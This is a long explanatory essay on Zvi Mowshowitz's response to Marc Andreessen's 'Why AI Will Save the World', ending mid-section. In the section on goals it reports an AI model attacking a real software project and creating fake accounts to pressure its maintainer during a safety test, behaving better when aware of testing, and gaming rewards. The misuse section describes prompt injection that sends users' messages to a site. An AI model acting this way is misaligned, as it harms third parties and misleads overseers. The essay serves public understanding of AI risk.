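# Zvi Mowshowitz's response to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

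## What did Mowshowitz publish about Andreessen's essay, and what did he delete?

On 6 June 2023 the American technology investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words against the fears that artificial intelligence will kill people, wreck society or put everyone out of work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the first of those fears very seriously, wrote a detailed rebuttal within two days and then deleted it. He instead published a short, dismissive comment in his weekly newsletter and, the following week, "The Dial of Progress", an essay that tried to explain why intelligent people were arguing so badly about AI. He later answered one of Andreessen's arguments at some length, but he never published the line-by-line rebuttal that people often remember.

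### The two men

Andreessen started out as a programmer. At the University of Illinois he co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the foundation of Netscape, the company that defined the early commercial internet. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm also known as a16z, which invests in young technology companies. He also writes essays. The technology newsletter Stratechery, in its introduction to *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, listed the 2023 essay as one of his three seminal pieces, along with "Why Software Is Eating the World" and "It's Time to Build". Anything he wrote about AI was going to reach readers well outside the industry.

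Mowshowitz writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*. By June 2023 he was publishing a numbered issue on AI every week, each many thousands of words long and mostly other people's posts with his comments underneath. In the notes to *E44: The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz* (2023), the podcast host Nathan Labenz calls him "an information hyperprocessor". Mowshowitz worried about AI systems that nobody had yet built, but he was not against the technology. He was using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and thought he should use it more, and he complained that regulators treat self-driving cars as far more dangerous than they are.

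### Extinction risk and alignment

The worry is called extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Many writers instead say "existential risk", a wider term that also covers futures where people survive but lose any prospect of a good life. Mowshowitz compared the two terms in *AI #15: The Principle of Charity* (2023), where he also first wrote about Andreessen's essay. He leaned toward "extinction", which he thought was perhaps slightly less accurate but much easier for most people to understand.

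Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. It is central to the case for extinction risk, because a system far more capable than people might be impossible to stop if it pursued a goal its makers never intended. Companies already have techniques that keep chatbots mostly well behaved. Mowshowitz expects most of these, if not all, "to fail exactly when we need them not to fail", meaning on systems smarter than humans. He grants that many people disagree and that he could be wrong.

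Andreessen uses "alignment" differently from Mowshowitz, which can confuse readers comparing the two. In Andreessen's essay, "AI alignment" is the term used by people worried about hate speech and misinformation, while "AI safety" is the older term used by those who think AI might literally kill everyone. So when Andreessen attacks alignment, he is mostly attacking speech codes, and Mowshowitz did not disagree with him about those in that week's newsletter.

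### The CAIS statement and Tyler Cowen's objection

On 30 May 2023, a week before Andreessen's essay, the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) issued a one-sentence warning. It urged the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", on a level with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI labs, some of the field's founders and hundreds of academics signed it.

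Mowshowitz thought this a very good sentence, largely because it answered one retort. Three days after the statement came out, the commentator Lakshya Jain wrote that he generally heard talk of AI causing human extinction only from people who had never engineered an AI system. Another commentator, Alyssa Vance, pointed to the list of signatures. The list shows that people who build these systems believe AI could cause human extinction, but it doesn't show that they are right.

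Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, called the sentence "a mistake from all points of view except perhaps that of the accelerationist", meaning someone who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. In *AI #15* Mowshowitz said he could not make sense of Cowen's reasons. He asked whether Cowen really thought it was bad for extinction risk if the major companies jointly said the risk existed, and whether drawing attention to the danger was itself dangerous. He also asked whether the organizers should have recruited car dealership owners in Republican districts, and whether Cowen thought the present course of AI development carried no extinction risk at all.

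Mowshowitz wrote that "the questions answer themselves," which seems too quick. A warning can backfire if it makes a technology sound powerful and so draws money and talent into it. By Mowshowitz's own later summary, Cowen argued in a 2022 conversation with the journalist Kelsey Piper that efforts to prevent extinction had on balance sped AI up. The car dealers are not an absurd idea either, if the aim is to move Congress. These points don't show that Cowen was right about the sentence, but they suggest that the questions were open to debate, and Mowshowitz did not debate them in print that week.

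Mowshowitz's puzzlement was plainly sincere, though. Elsewhere in the same issue, he quoted Cowen's guesses about which skills AI will make more valuable and strongly agreed with several of them. He could not see how the same person had written both things. He said he had a theory about it, as part of a larger pattern, and would explain later.

### Two drafts, both deleted

Andreessen's essay appeared during this dispute. He told Stratechery's Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", a remark Rachel Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023). The essay argues against several fears, including killer AI, mass unemployment, crippling inequality and misuse by bad people, and treats the public alarm about them as a moral panic. Andreessen's firm promoted it with a podcast, *AI Will Save The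 World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which he told one of his partners why the free market should decide the future of AI.

Mowshowitz published his newsletter on 8 June, the day after wildfire smoke turned New York's sky orange. He wrote that everyone indoors was coughing and he could not think fully straight, so he was going with what he had. He said two thinkers he greatly respected had published posts with "remarkably terrible" arguments. He had written detailed responses to both, "then realized that was completely missing the point, and deleted them". The following week he would set out his model of what was going on.

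Mowshowitz names no one in that opening passage, but he almost certainly meant Cowen and Andreessen. Later in *AI #15* he promises a theory about the two of them, and "The Dial of Progress" opens with the same pair and the same two posts.

The only evidence for the drafts is Mowshowitz's own account. It is fairly believable, since he gave it at once, repeated it a week later with more detail and had nothing obvious to gain from inventing it. He had at most two days to write and delete the Andreessen draft, which limits how polished it can have been. Nobody can say which of Andreessen's points he answered, or how well, so crediting him with a particular rebuttal from that week is guesswork.

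The newsletter's title refers to the principle of charity, the rule of reading an opponent's words in their most reasonable sense. Mowshowitz could find no reasonable sense in these arguments, but he trusted both men to want good things for the world, so he was charitable about their motives instead. He wrote that if he was right about the cause, "I truly sympathize", though he still wished they would stop.

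Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, had written that most people worried about AI extinction are sincere, as are most people worried about AI bias, and that only those open to both possibilities can have a fruitful discussion. Mowshowitz replied in the same issue that at some point you do have to call out bad faith. But he set a very high standard for doing so, and by his count only one case in all his newsletters had met it.

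### What he did say about Andreessen

The passage on Andreessen in *AI #15* is under 200 words long and appears near the end, in a regular section on people who are not worried about AI killing everyone. Mowshowitz writes that Andreessen is worried only that AI might not move forward as fast as possible on all fronts. He says anyone who thought the era of name-calling was over should look at the essay and the reaction to it. He calls the arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author", again promises a theory, and again declares sympathy with the motives, "although not the method".

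Mowshowitz sent his readers elsewhere for actual criticism. He linked to the AI researcher Sherjil Ozair, who called the essay "Cargo Cult Optimism", and to a Twitter thread in which people he respected tried to make sense of it. He also shared an exchange in which the engineer Paul Crowley told the journalist Matthew Yglesias that the right word for Andreessen's case against extinction risk was "Bulverism". This is C. S. Lewis's term for explaining why an opponent holds a view instead of showing that the view is wrong. Yglesias was glad to have the word, because he had noticed that Andreessen seemed to offer no actual argument.

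The label fits much of the essay, where Andreessen speculates about the money, vanity and cult membership of people who fear AI. It doesn't fit the earlier part, where he supports his view by arguing that a machine is not alive and so wants nothing. That argument may be weak, but a point-by-point reply would have had to address it.

Mowshowitz responded at greater length to other skeptics in the same issue. He quoted and answered a long paragraph from the writer Mike Solana, who had accused nearly everyone who claimed to fear AI of lying. He did much the same with Noah Giansiracusa, who had described talk of extinction as a public-relations exercise by the effective altruism movement. So his response to Andreessen was short because he had deleted the rest, not because he was usually brief with people he disagreed with.

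### The following weeks

Mowshowitz published "The Dial of Progress" in the week of 12 June. In it, he discusses Cowen and Andreessen together and proposes that such advocates think public debate can only turn progress as a whole up or down. The essay is about why they argue as they do and does not go through Andreessen's claims.

Mowshowitz gave his fullest account of the missing rebuttal in that Thursday's newsletter. He wrote that his first approach had been a point-by-point rebuttal, but he dropped it because it would have been extremely difficult to write without ranting. He also thought it would have missed the point, because he did not believe the people making the arguments thought them valid. He instead recommended a point-by-point reply by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which he said was more polite than he could have managed. He thought some of Patel's answers missed the mark and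 that Patel had overlooked some obvious rejoinders, but also that Patel had found some he would have missed himself. Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter. Readers who remember a line-by-line response from that month may well be thinking of Patel's.

The usual account of the 22 June issue needs correcting. Antonio García Martínez, a writer and podcast host with a large following, had asked on Twitter whether anyone had produced a serious rebuttal of Andreessen. Mowshowitz answered that the essay does not engage with most arguments for extinction risk, and offered to respond to any specific point. He was milder about the lesser dangers. He said Andreessen's dismissals of them came down to trusting that people will figure things out as they go, and that he shared that trust in many places.

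García Martínez took up the offer and picked Andreessen's complaint that the fear of extinction is unscientific because no test could falsify it. Mowshowitz called this the best objection in the essay and published about ten replies, some borrowed from the machine learning researcher David Krueger. He argued that people make almost all major decisions without anything like a scientific test, so requiring one would rule out far too much. One could just as well demand a falsifiable test of the claim that AI is safe, he said. Some experiments would settle the matter, but the obvious ones would kill everyone if the fear were correct. He also said that alignment researchers make and test falsifiable claims all the time.

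He also said his estimate of the danger would fall substantially if developers got better at controlling current systems on the first attempt, if researchers made progress in reading what goes on inside a model, or if a clearly less capable system aligned a clearly more capable one without outside help. That answers the charge that no evidence could count against him, though he conceded that he could not think of a single safe and plausible experiment that would bring his estimate below 1 percent.

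This is the closest thing to the deleted draft that Mowshowitz published. It covers one argument out of many, and he wrote it two weeks after the essay because someone with an audience had asked. The same issue contains his reaction to a podcast on which Andreessen called rogue AI a logically incoherent concept. Mowshowitz found this worse than the essay and said he was adding Andreessen to his "do not cover" list, alongside Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

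Mowshowitz kept the resolution for a week. On 29 June he shared clips from Andreessen's interview with the author Sam Harris, gleefully observing that Andreessen, too, now seemed willing to bomb a rogue data center if necessary. He was joking at Andreessen's expense and did not attempt a rebuttal. That summer he was also a guest in longer conversations with Labenz, in an episode released on 11 July, and with the economist Russ Roberts, on the podcast *EconTalk*. He talked about the wider AI debate and, with Roberts, about the dial.

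## How well do Andreessen's main arguments hold up?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) first claims that intelligence improves almost everything in human life, from health and income to raising children, and that AI would give everyone more of it. Every child would have an infinitely patient tutor, every scientist and political leader would have an adviser, and the economy might have its greatest boom ever. He then takes up five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four and accepts the fifth. He ends by adding the danger that China gets ahead, which he thinks is worse than any of them.

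Andreessen's critics agree with some of these arguments. Dwarkesh Patel, whose point-by-point reply Mowshowitz recommended, agreed that people overstate the risks of misinformation and inequality. On EconTalk (2023), Mowshowitz called himself an optimist about "mundane" risks, such as deepfakes and lost jobs, and said his views on them were in many ways very similar to Cowen's and Andreessen's. He thought what AI was already doing for people was "unabashedly good".

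Andreessen accuses people who fear AI will take jobs of the lump of labor fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work machines take is lost to people. He argues that machines make goods cheaper, and people spend what they save on other things, which somebody has to produce. Mowshowitz agrees about the near future, since he thinks plenty of jobs are already waiting for workers. But Andreessen says the cycle would repeat even if machines could do all human work. It isn't clear why it would, because if AI can also do the new jobs more cheaply, employers have little reason to hire people for them. Economists can answer that people would keep whatever work the machines are relatively worst at, but that work might not pay a decent wage.

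The journalist Robert Wright (2024), in *Marc Andreessen's Mindless Techno-optimism*, objects instead to Andreessen's use of history. Andreessen thinks events refuted the outsourcing panic of the 2000s, because by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. Wright points out that the fear was about American workers losing jobs to countries like China, and worldwide figures don't show whether that happened. He is right about this, and he also agrees with Andreessen that technology tends to make people richer in the long run. Andreessen has since played down the speed of change, saying in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) that utopians and doomers both expect it to come faster than it will.

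### Can something that isn't alive have goals?

Andreessen says the fear of extinction rests on a category error, because it gives AI a property that things of its kind can't have. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution primed them to, and that AI has no such history. Since AI is math and code that people build, own and control, he says, it has no goals and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

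Andreessen is right about evolution, and his point is a good reply to anyone who expects a machine to become hostile on its own. But it doesn't address what most alignment researchers fear. A chess program isn't alive and doesn't want things the way a person does, yet it picks moves that make it more likely to win, and it will beat nearly anyone. Modern AI adds a complication because nobody writes out the rules a language model follows. Developers choose a score, let the system try things, and repeatedly strengthen whatever raised the score. The resulting system is good at raising the score, sometimes in ways the developers never thought of and wouldn't have allowed.

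In the week before Andreessen's essay, a false story circulated that would have been a perfect example of an AI gaming its instructions. Vice reported that in a simulated test, an Air Force drone that earned points for destroying targets killed its operator because he kept calling it off. When the trainers penalized that, it destroyed the tower that relayed his orders. The colonel who had told the story then said that nobody had run such a test and that he had been describing a thought experiment. Mowshowitz had held the story back to check it, and in *AI #15* he explained why people should have been more suspicious. He still thought a system rewarded in that way could well behave that way, and he pointed to researcher Victoria Krakovna's catalog of real cases in which AI systems had gamed their instructions.

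When EconTalk host Russ Roberts raised the evolution argument with him, Mowshowitz said he was "not sure it's even wrong", because it doesn't address what a system trained in a particular way is likely to do. Natural selection only means that whatever multiplies successfully becomes more common. He sees a similar process in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a system for good results, and in the market, where AI systems that gather resources or persuade people to copy them will spread.

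Roberts had a better objection, which was that a machine would need both the ability to wipe people out and some interest in doing it. He noted that the world still has plenty of mice although humans are far cleverer. Mowshowitz replied that mice survive because nobody has an affordable way to remove them without damaging the ecosystem. He added that many people are enthusiastic about releasing sterilizing mosquitoes to shrink the mosquito population, even though they don't think mosquitoes are inherently bad. His reply answers the point about interest well, but any claim about ability remains a forecast about machines that nobody had built.

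Mowshowitz told Roberts that he worries less about sudden extermination than about what happens if researchers avoid it. AI systems would then work more efficiently without human involvement, so ordinary competition would keep pushing people out until the future no longer depended on what humans need. Andreessen's assurance that AI is "owned by people" and "controlled by people" doesn't address this risk, because the owners would be the ones handing over control, each for a sensible reason. Patel made a simpler point about control by noting that the engineers who built Chernobyl didn't want it to melt down.

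Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, so he has no stake in defending the doomers. He noticed that Andreessen describes AI inconsistently, as infinitely compassionate when it tutors a child but as mere code when somebody asks whether it might do harm. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" only describes how the tutor behaves, but then "hostile" can also describe how a machine behaves, and whether the machine is alive no longer matters.

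Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. He asks what would falsify it, a question Mowshowitz later answered at length, and how anyone would know they were "getting into a danger zone". He is partly right. If the theory is that AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough not to, no amount of good behavior can disprove it, and a government can't write a sensible rule without something to measure. But the large prediction depends on smaller ones that people can test now. One is that a capable system will sometimes do harm nobody asked for while carrying out a task.

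The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw this happen in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

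The institute ran the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and fake accounts are far less serious than extinction. Still, the incident is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster. Whether or not Claude Mythos 5 wants anything, it set about harming a stranger's project by deceiving people. Newer Claude models attacked less, which is encouraging, but their output also more often included statements that they were in a test, so nobody can be sure how much of the improvement would last outside one.

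Andreessen suggests that some builders of AI exaggerate the danger to make their work sound important, as he thinks Robert Oppenheimer did with the atomic bomb, and that other people are paid to be alarmed. He calls the AI risk movement as a whole an apocalypse cult, and supports this by copying Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserting AI terms in brackets.

Paul Crowley's charge of Bulverism, which means assuming a view is wrong and explaining why people hold it instead of refuting it, is fair here. Andreessen promises to consider his opponents' arguments "on their merits", but he gives them a few paragraphs and spends more on motives. Calling his opponents a cult also doesn't show that their arguments are wrong.

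Motives do matter in one case, the CAIS statement, which gave no reasons and relied on the authority of the people who signed it. When experts ask for trust, it is fair to ask what they stand to gain. Their motives are a reason to discount the signatures, but they don't answer the argument about training and scores.

### Misuse

Andreessen agrees that deliberate misuse is a real danger, because AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He rejects a ban, arguing that AI, unlike plutonium, is only math and code, which anyone can learn from free courses, and that stopping its spread would take a world government watching every computer. Instead, he says police can use existing laws to prevent or prosecute hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons. He also wants governments and companies to use AI for cyberdefense and biological defense, because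 the capabilities that help attackers also help defenders.

Andreessen's argument against a total ban is convincing, but few of the proposals then under discussion were total bans. *AI #15* alone covers licensing, audits and legal liability, all of which Andreessen leaves out when he presents the choice as one between a police state and existing law. Existing law mostly applies after the harm is done, which is tolerable for bank fraud but inadequate against someone who means to start an epidemic and die in it, since that person has no reason to fear prosecution.

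Jacobs asks who would build the defenses, given that Andreessen wants government out of the way. This isn't quite fair, because Andreessen's closing plan has governments working with private companies to build them. Jacobs's stronger point is that this plan would let the state pay people like Andreessen but not regulate them. He also objects to the claim that AI's benefits could "offset" its harms, because progress against disease does not compensate the victims of an attack.

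The outcome then depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more, and Mowshowitz was more pessimistic about that than his general optimism would suggest. In *AI #15* he described new research on attacking voice assistants with commands pitched too high for most adults to hear, which an attacker could hide in a website or an app. Humans had found this vulnerability, and he took it as a sign that the world is full of others like it, in systems that people had secured only against human attackers working at human speed. "We are not ready," he wrote. He also worried about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to a chatbot in a web page, for example in white text on a white background. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, had shown ChatGPT visiting one such page and then sending each of the user's later messages to the site.

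Evidence from 2026 favors Andreessen on biology, at least for now. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work takes manual skill as well as information, which people worried about chatbots and bioweapons had often overlooked. But the participants were beginners using models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a better model.

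Andreessen's argument has had a harder test in computer security. On 21 October 2026 the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web (2026) in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Defenders therefore found them first, as Andreessen said they could. But word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Within five days attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, though nobody had reported mass exploitation.

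This is a narrow success for defensive AI. After a flaw is found, thousands of separate organizations must each install the fix before they are protected, and attackers can start from the same information on the same day. Andreessen's remedy needs someone to speed up installation, which AI does not do automatically.

### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle observed that a regulation often has two kinds of supporters. Baptists sincerely believe in it, as devout Christians believed in banning alcohol, while bootleggers profit from it, as smugglers did once the legal bars closed. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear AI ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government kept out start-ups and open-source rivals.

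Andreessen thinks the bootleggers often get what they want, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. The result is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted it to deal with banks "too big to fail", and he says those banks are now much larger.

Regulatory capture is common, and Mowshowitz doesn't deny it. In *AI #15* he discussed Matthew Yglesias's remark that the two sides were talking past each other, with one saying that AI has special properties and the other repeating the standard libertarian objections to regulation. Mowshowitz wished people applied those objections to everything. He found AI unusual because so many supporters of regulating it "actually buy the correct general anti-regulation argument" but want an exception. He could easily imagine rules that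 were worse than none. He also relayed David Krueger's worry that governments would end up with pure capture because nobody yet knew how to write an effective rule.

So the disagreement is about whether AI deserves the exception, and the capture argument can't settle that. It shows that regulation does some harm. That harm isn't worth accepting if the chance of extinction is negligible, but if the chance is one in twenty, leaving a few AI companies with little competition would be a small harm by comparison. Andreessen admits that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", so he still needs his first argument, about toasters, to show that the Baptists are wrong.

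Mowshowitz only sketched the exception. He would choose which systems a rule covers by their inputs, then consider exempting those that are provably narrow. He expected companies to design systems to evade whatever definition the law used. CAIS had followed its one-sentence warning with three proposals, on legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and human oversight. He complained that these were aimed more at everyday harms than at extinction.

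Andreessen weakens his case by stretching the word "bootlegger" to cover anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic". Yandle's bootleggers make money from the rule itself, whereas a university researcher who worries about AI doesn't profit in that way when Congress passes a law. Jacobs followed the link that Andreessen gives for universities paying people to attack AI, and found a Stanford project whose researchers reported many benefits along with some concerns. If a financial interest is enough, the label also fits Andreessen, whose firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to a count cited by TIME.

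The theory got a good test in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would not require outside evaluators to have a license. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

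A leading AI company was privately drafting the law that would govern it, as Andreessen's argument would lead one to expect. But he predicted that such a company would seek barriers to keep competitors out, whereas critics of this bill complained that it required too little. Those critics were the "Baptists", the sincere reformers who he had said unwittingly provide cover for self-interested "bootleggers". Industry can capture a law by making it weak as well as strict, and Andreessen never discusses the danger of weak rules. He still opposes strict ones. In *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS, he names regulation among the biggest barriers to progress.

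### China

Andreessen argues that the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and the West does not. He says the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that system through its 5G networks, its foreign loans and apps like TikTok. He borrows Ronald Reagan's line about the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose", and says the West should win by driving AI into its economy as fast and as hard as possible.

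Andreessen claims that it would be very bad for an authoritarian government to control the most powerful technology in the world, and hardly any of his critics dispute this. He also claims that developing AI quickly therefore makes the West safer, but this assumes that whoever builds a powerful AI will be able to control it. If they can't, it makes little difference which country builds it.

Patel replied that China would probably ignore alignment, and that much of the harm from its winning the AI race would come from that. An American company that skipped the same work in order to win would cause the harm it was racing to prevent. Patel may be wrong about China, since a government that wants AI to enforce its politics has a strong reason to make it obedient. But the argument about racing still holds, because a hurried developer in any country could skip alignment work.

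Mowshowitz did not answer the China argument in *AI #15*. He came closest when he mentioned a Chinese start-up, MiniMax, and a new open-source model from the United Arab Emirates, and remarked that "yes, other countries are attempting to compete". But the pressure he described to Roberts, which favors systems with the fewest people in the loop, would presumably be stronger between rival states than between rival firms.

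Wright wants to slow AI down rather than race to build it. He isn't against AI, but he fears it will arrive too fast and with too little thought, and he believes only governments can slow it, eventually by acting together around the world. He doesn't explain how to get China to join such an agreement, or what to do if it signs and cheats. Andreessen's argument is strongest against proposals like this, because a slowdown that only one side observes would give the other the lead.

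By late 2026 the strongest public models were American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers were some months behind, but they made the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon released an open model called Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*.

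A lead of months gives some support to Andreessen's worry, since the United States could lose it through a fairly short pause. Yet three and a half years of very rapid development have not produced a secure lead, and he never says how large a lead would count as winning. He also wanted no regulatory barriers at all to open-source AI and wanted Western AI to dominate everywhere, "including ultimately inside China itself", but Chinese open models now spread freely through the West.

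## How did Mowshowitz explain the weakness of the arguments?

Mowshowitz thought Andreessen could have foreseen many of the objections to his essay, because people had been publishing them for years. He thought much the same of Cowen's attack on the CAIS statement, but he didn't doubt either man's intelligence or intentions. His explanation in "The Dial of Progress" was that they were trying to push progress as a whole up rather than get the individual points right.

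The essay begins with Isaac Asimov's remark that there is a single light of science, and that to brighten it anywhere is to brighten it everywhere. Mowshowitz imagines a dial that works the same way. When it goes up, people need fewer permissions, so they build more houses and power plants, do more science and get richer, though some get hurt or lose their jobs. Turning it down prevents some of those accidents and job losses, but people build less and may never find out what they missed.

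### The case for cheering

Mowshowitz doesn't number the steps of the reasoning he attributes to Cowen and Andreessen, but it comes to this:

1. Public debate in 2023 can't handle nuance.
2. Restrictions on different activities, from AI to energy to housing, therefore tighten or loosen together.
3. Civilization will prosper if they loosen and perish if they tighten.
4. Any talk of AI's dangers, however accurate, tightens them.
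5. So anyone who wants a good future should cheer for progress in whatever way works, whether or not each point is true.

Someone can accept all of this without thinking AI is safe. They would ideally support progress nearly everywhere and make a narrow exception for extinction risk, since, as Mowshowitz puts it, "Progress is no use if you are dead." But they expect any attempt at this exception to fail, because the new rules would favor insiders and hamper everyday uses of AI without addressing the real danger, and the damage would spread to other fields. They can still support private work on safety, as Cowen had, or quietly persuade officials, but they can't raise the alarm in public.

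If Mowshowitz is right, a clever writer may keep using an argument after critics have refuted it, because the writer cares only about how it affects the dial.

### One dial in the pandemic

Mowshowitz's main example is Covid. He thinks the best response would have been to weigh the costs and health effects of each measure separately and adjust as the evidence came in. Instead, most people joined either a camp that always wanted to do more about the virus or one that wanted to get back to normal, and the two camps fought over how strict the overall response should be.

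Cowen had said something very similar at the time, in a Twitter exchange with Robin Hanson, a fellow economist at George Mason University. Hanson had proposed deliberately infecting young people in a controlled way to reduce total harm. On 31 March 2020 he complained that Cowen had labelled an article "Hansonian Netherlands". The article was about the weak Dutch lockdown, which let large numbers of people catch the virus at a controlled pace. Hanson said he had only ever argued for combining controlled infection with isolation. Cowen changed the wording but said that in practice Hanson's plan would amount to the same thing.

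Hanson asked for an argument. Cowen answered that everything "gets filtered through public choice", the economists' term for how politics actually works, and that Hanson would not be in charge of a technocracy. Hanson pointed out that he mainly wanted governments to let small groups choose to be infected, and had not proposed a government program. Cowen replied that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent." Hanson asked whether he meant that people would confuse this freedom with a call to let the virus spread unchecked, and Cowen said yes.

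This exchange is the best evidence in the essay. Cowen himself said, three years before the argument about AI, that public debate can't handle fine distinctions. But he said it openly, as his reason for rejecting a proposal. The exchange doesn't show that he would defend his side with arguments he knew were bad, and it provides no evidence about Andreessen.

Mowshowitz admits that even Covid did not fit the model perfectly. Over time people became more sensible about masks, surfaces, singing and the difference between indoors and outdoors. He credits those who were willing to support the sensible version of a policy while opposing the dumb one. Without them, he says, nobody in power would have had a reason to choose the sensible version.

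One commenter on the essay took this further and blamed the bluntness on the elites. The commenter argued that officials could have said masks were scarce and hospital workers needed them most. Instead, they assumed people couldn't follow that, so they said masks didn't work and later had to say that they did. If this is right, the belief that the public can't handle nuance is partly self-fulfilling, because leaders who hold it stop offering any.

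Mowshowitz also imagines a version of the pandemic closer to his own position on AI. In it, you have strong evidence of a 50 percent chance that Covid will mutate into a threat to human survival unless the world suppresses it. Slightly stricter lockdowns would barely help. You would need a bold research project and real suppression, quickly, and hardly anyone would take you seriously. Simply joining the camp that wants more restrictions would probably make things worse. He calls what to do in that situation a "good question" and doesn't answer it.

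### What he would do with the dial

Mowshowitz also wants the dial turned up. If he controlled it, he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go". He can imagine a setting that would be too high, but he doesn't expect it to be available in the real world. He holds this view even though he thinks AI may kill everyone, and he grants that turning the dial up could get everyone killed sooner.

He would take the chance because he thinks a richer and calmer society would make better decisions, including about AI. People who have a future worth protecting are more willing to make sacrifices for it. He thinks this also applies to Cowen and Andreessen, who have put their hopes in AI because they are losing the fight for progress in most other fields. If housing and energy were booming, they would feel less need to defend AI at any risk.

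Mowshowitz rejects treating arguments as soldiers, which means backing every argument on your own side and attacking every one on the other, whatever its quality. His examples include name-calling, Bulverism and demanding proof from only one side. He understands the temptation but asks everyone to stop, regardless of what the other side is doing. He wants this because he thinks humanity will survive advanced AI only by finding carefully designed solutions, and people can't find those in a debate where nobody cares whether the details are right.

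### The trades

Mowshowitz then offers a bargain. He says each side thinks the other is betraying a shared cause, but a bargain should be possible because both want progress and neither wants to die.

Mowshowitz first proposes a frank discussion of whether the single-dial model is true and what would improve humanity's chances. He argues that this is safe because a public that ignores nuance will ignore the discussion too, and if the public does pay attention to nuance, that reason for avoiding it no longer applies.

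He also suggests that people worried about extinction could do more private, targeted work with AI labs and government officials and less to alarm the public. In return, advocates of progress could privately support that work. Alternatively, the people who are worried could ask for equal investment in solutions instead of a slowdown. Here he borrows from Jason Crawford, a writer on progress who had published a plea for "solutionism", and from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested spending about as much money and effort on making sure AI doesn't kill us as on making it more capable. Mowshowitz concedes that this ratio is far higher than the one at companies such as Anthropic. But he notes that people already devote most of their resources to civilizing one another, and he sees no reason to expect machines to be easier to civilize.

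In the last trade Mowshowitz proposes, those who fear AI would campaign for progress in housing, energy, transport, immigration and medicine, as he was already trying to do. Advocates of progress would shift their attention to the same fields and stop making bad arguments about extinction. Cowen had said in a lecture that he was tired of talking about extinction risks, and Mowshowitz suggests that Cowen could decline to discuss them in public.

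The offer assumes that each side can deliver what it promises. One commenter doubted this, because mass movements are hard to direct and one against AI might arise even if nobody in the existing debate wanted it. Mowshowitz couldn't promise that millions of frightened voters would campaign quietly, even if he did so himself. The commenter thought it more realistic for the worried side to start promoting progress in other fields, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

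### Does everything move together?

Taken literally, the claim that all restrictions move together is false. A commenter pointed out that countries slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping the rest of technology. Computing advanced rapidly during the same decades in which nuclear construction stalled. Another reader observed that most people want governments to control superweapons and don't think of this as opposing progress.

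Mowshowitz calls the model incomplete and says only that the dial "somewhat exists". This limited claim is easier to defend, since a habit of demanding permission can plausibly spread from one field to the next. But it also weakens the justification for using bad arguments, because if people can sometimes make an exception for a dangerous technology, someone who believes AI might be dangerous should at least try to get them to make one for AI.

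The commenter who brought up nuclear power also argued that a true single-dial model might support the opposite conclusion. If people can't tell dangerous technologies from safe ones, they are not fit to handle ever more powerful inventions, and perhaps they should turn the dial down. The practical conclusion therefore depends heavily on the assumption that stagnation is the greater danger. Cowen and Andreessen may well be right about that, but people who fear extinction dispute it.

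### Do they believe their own arguments?

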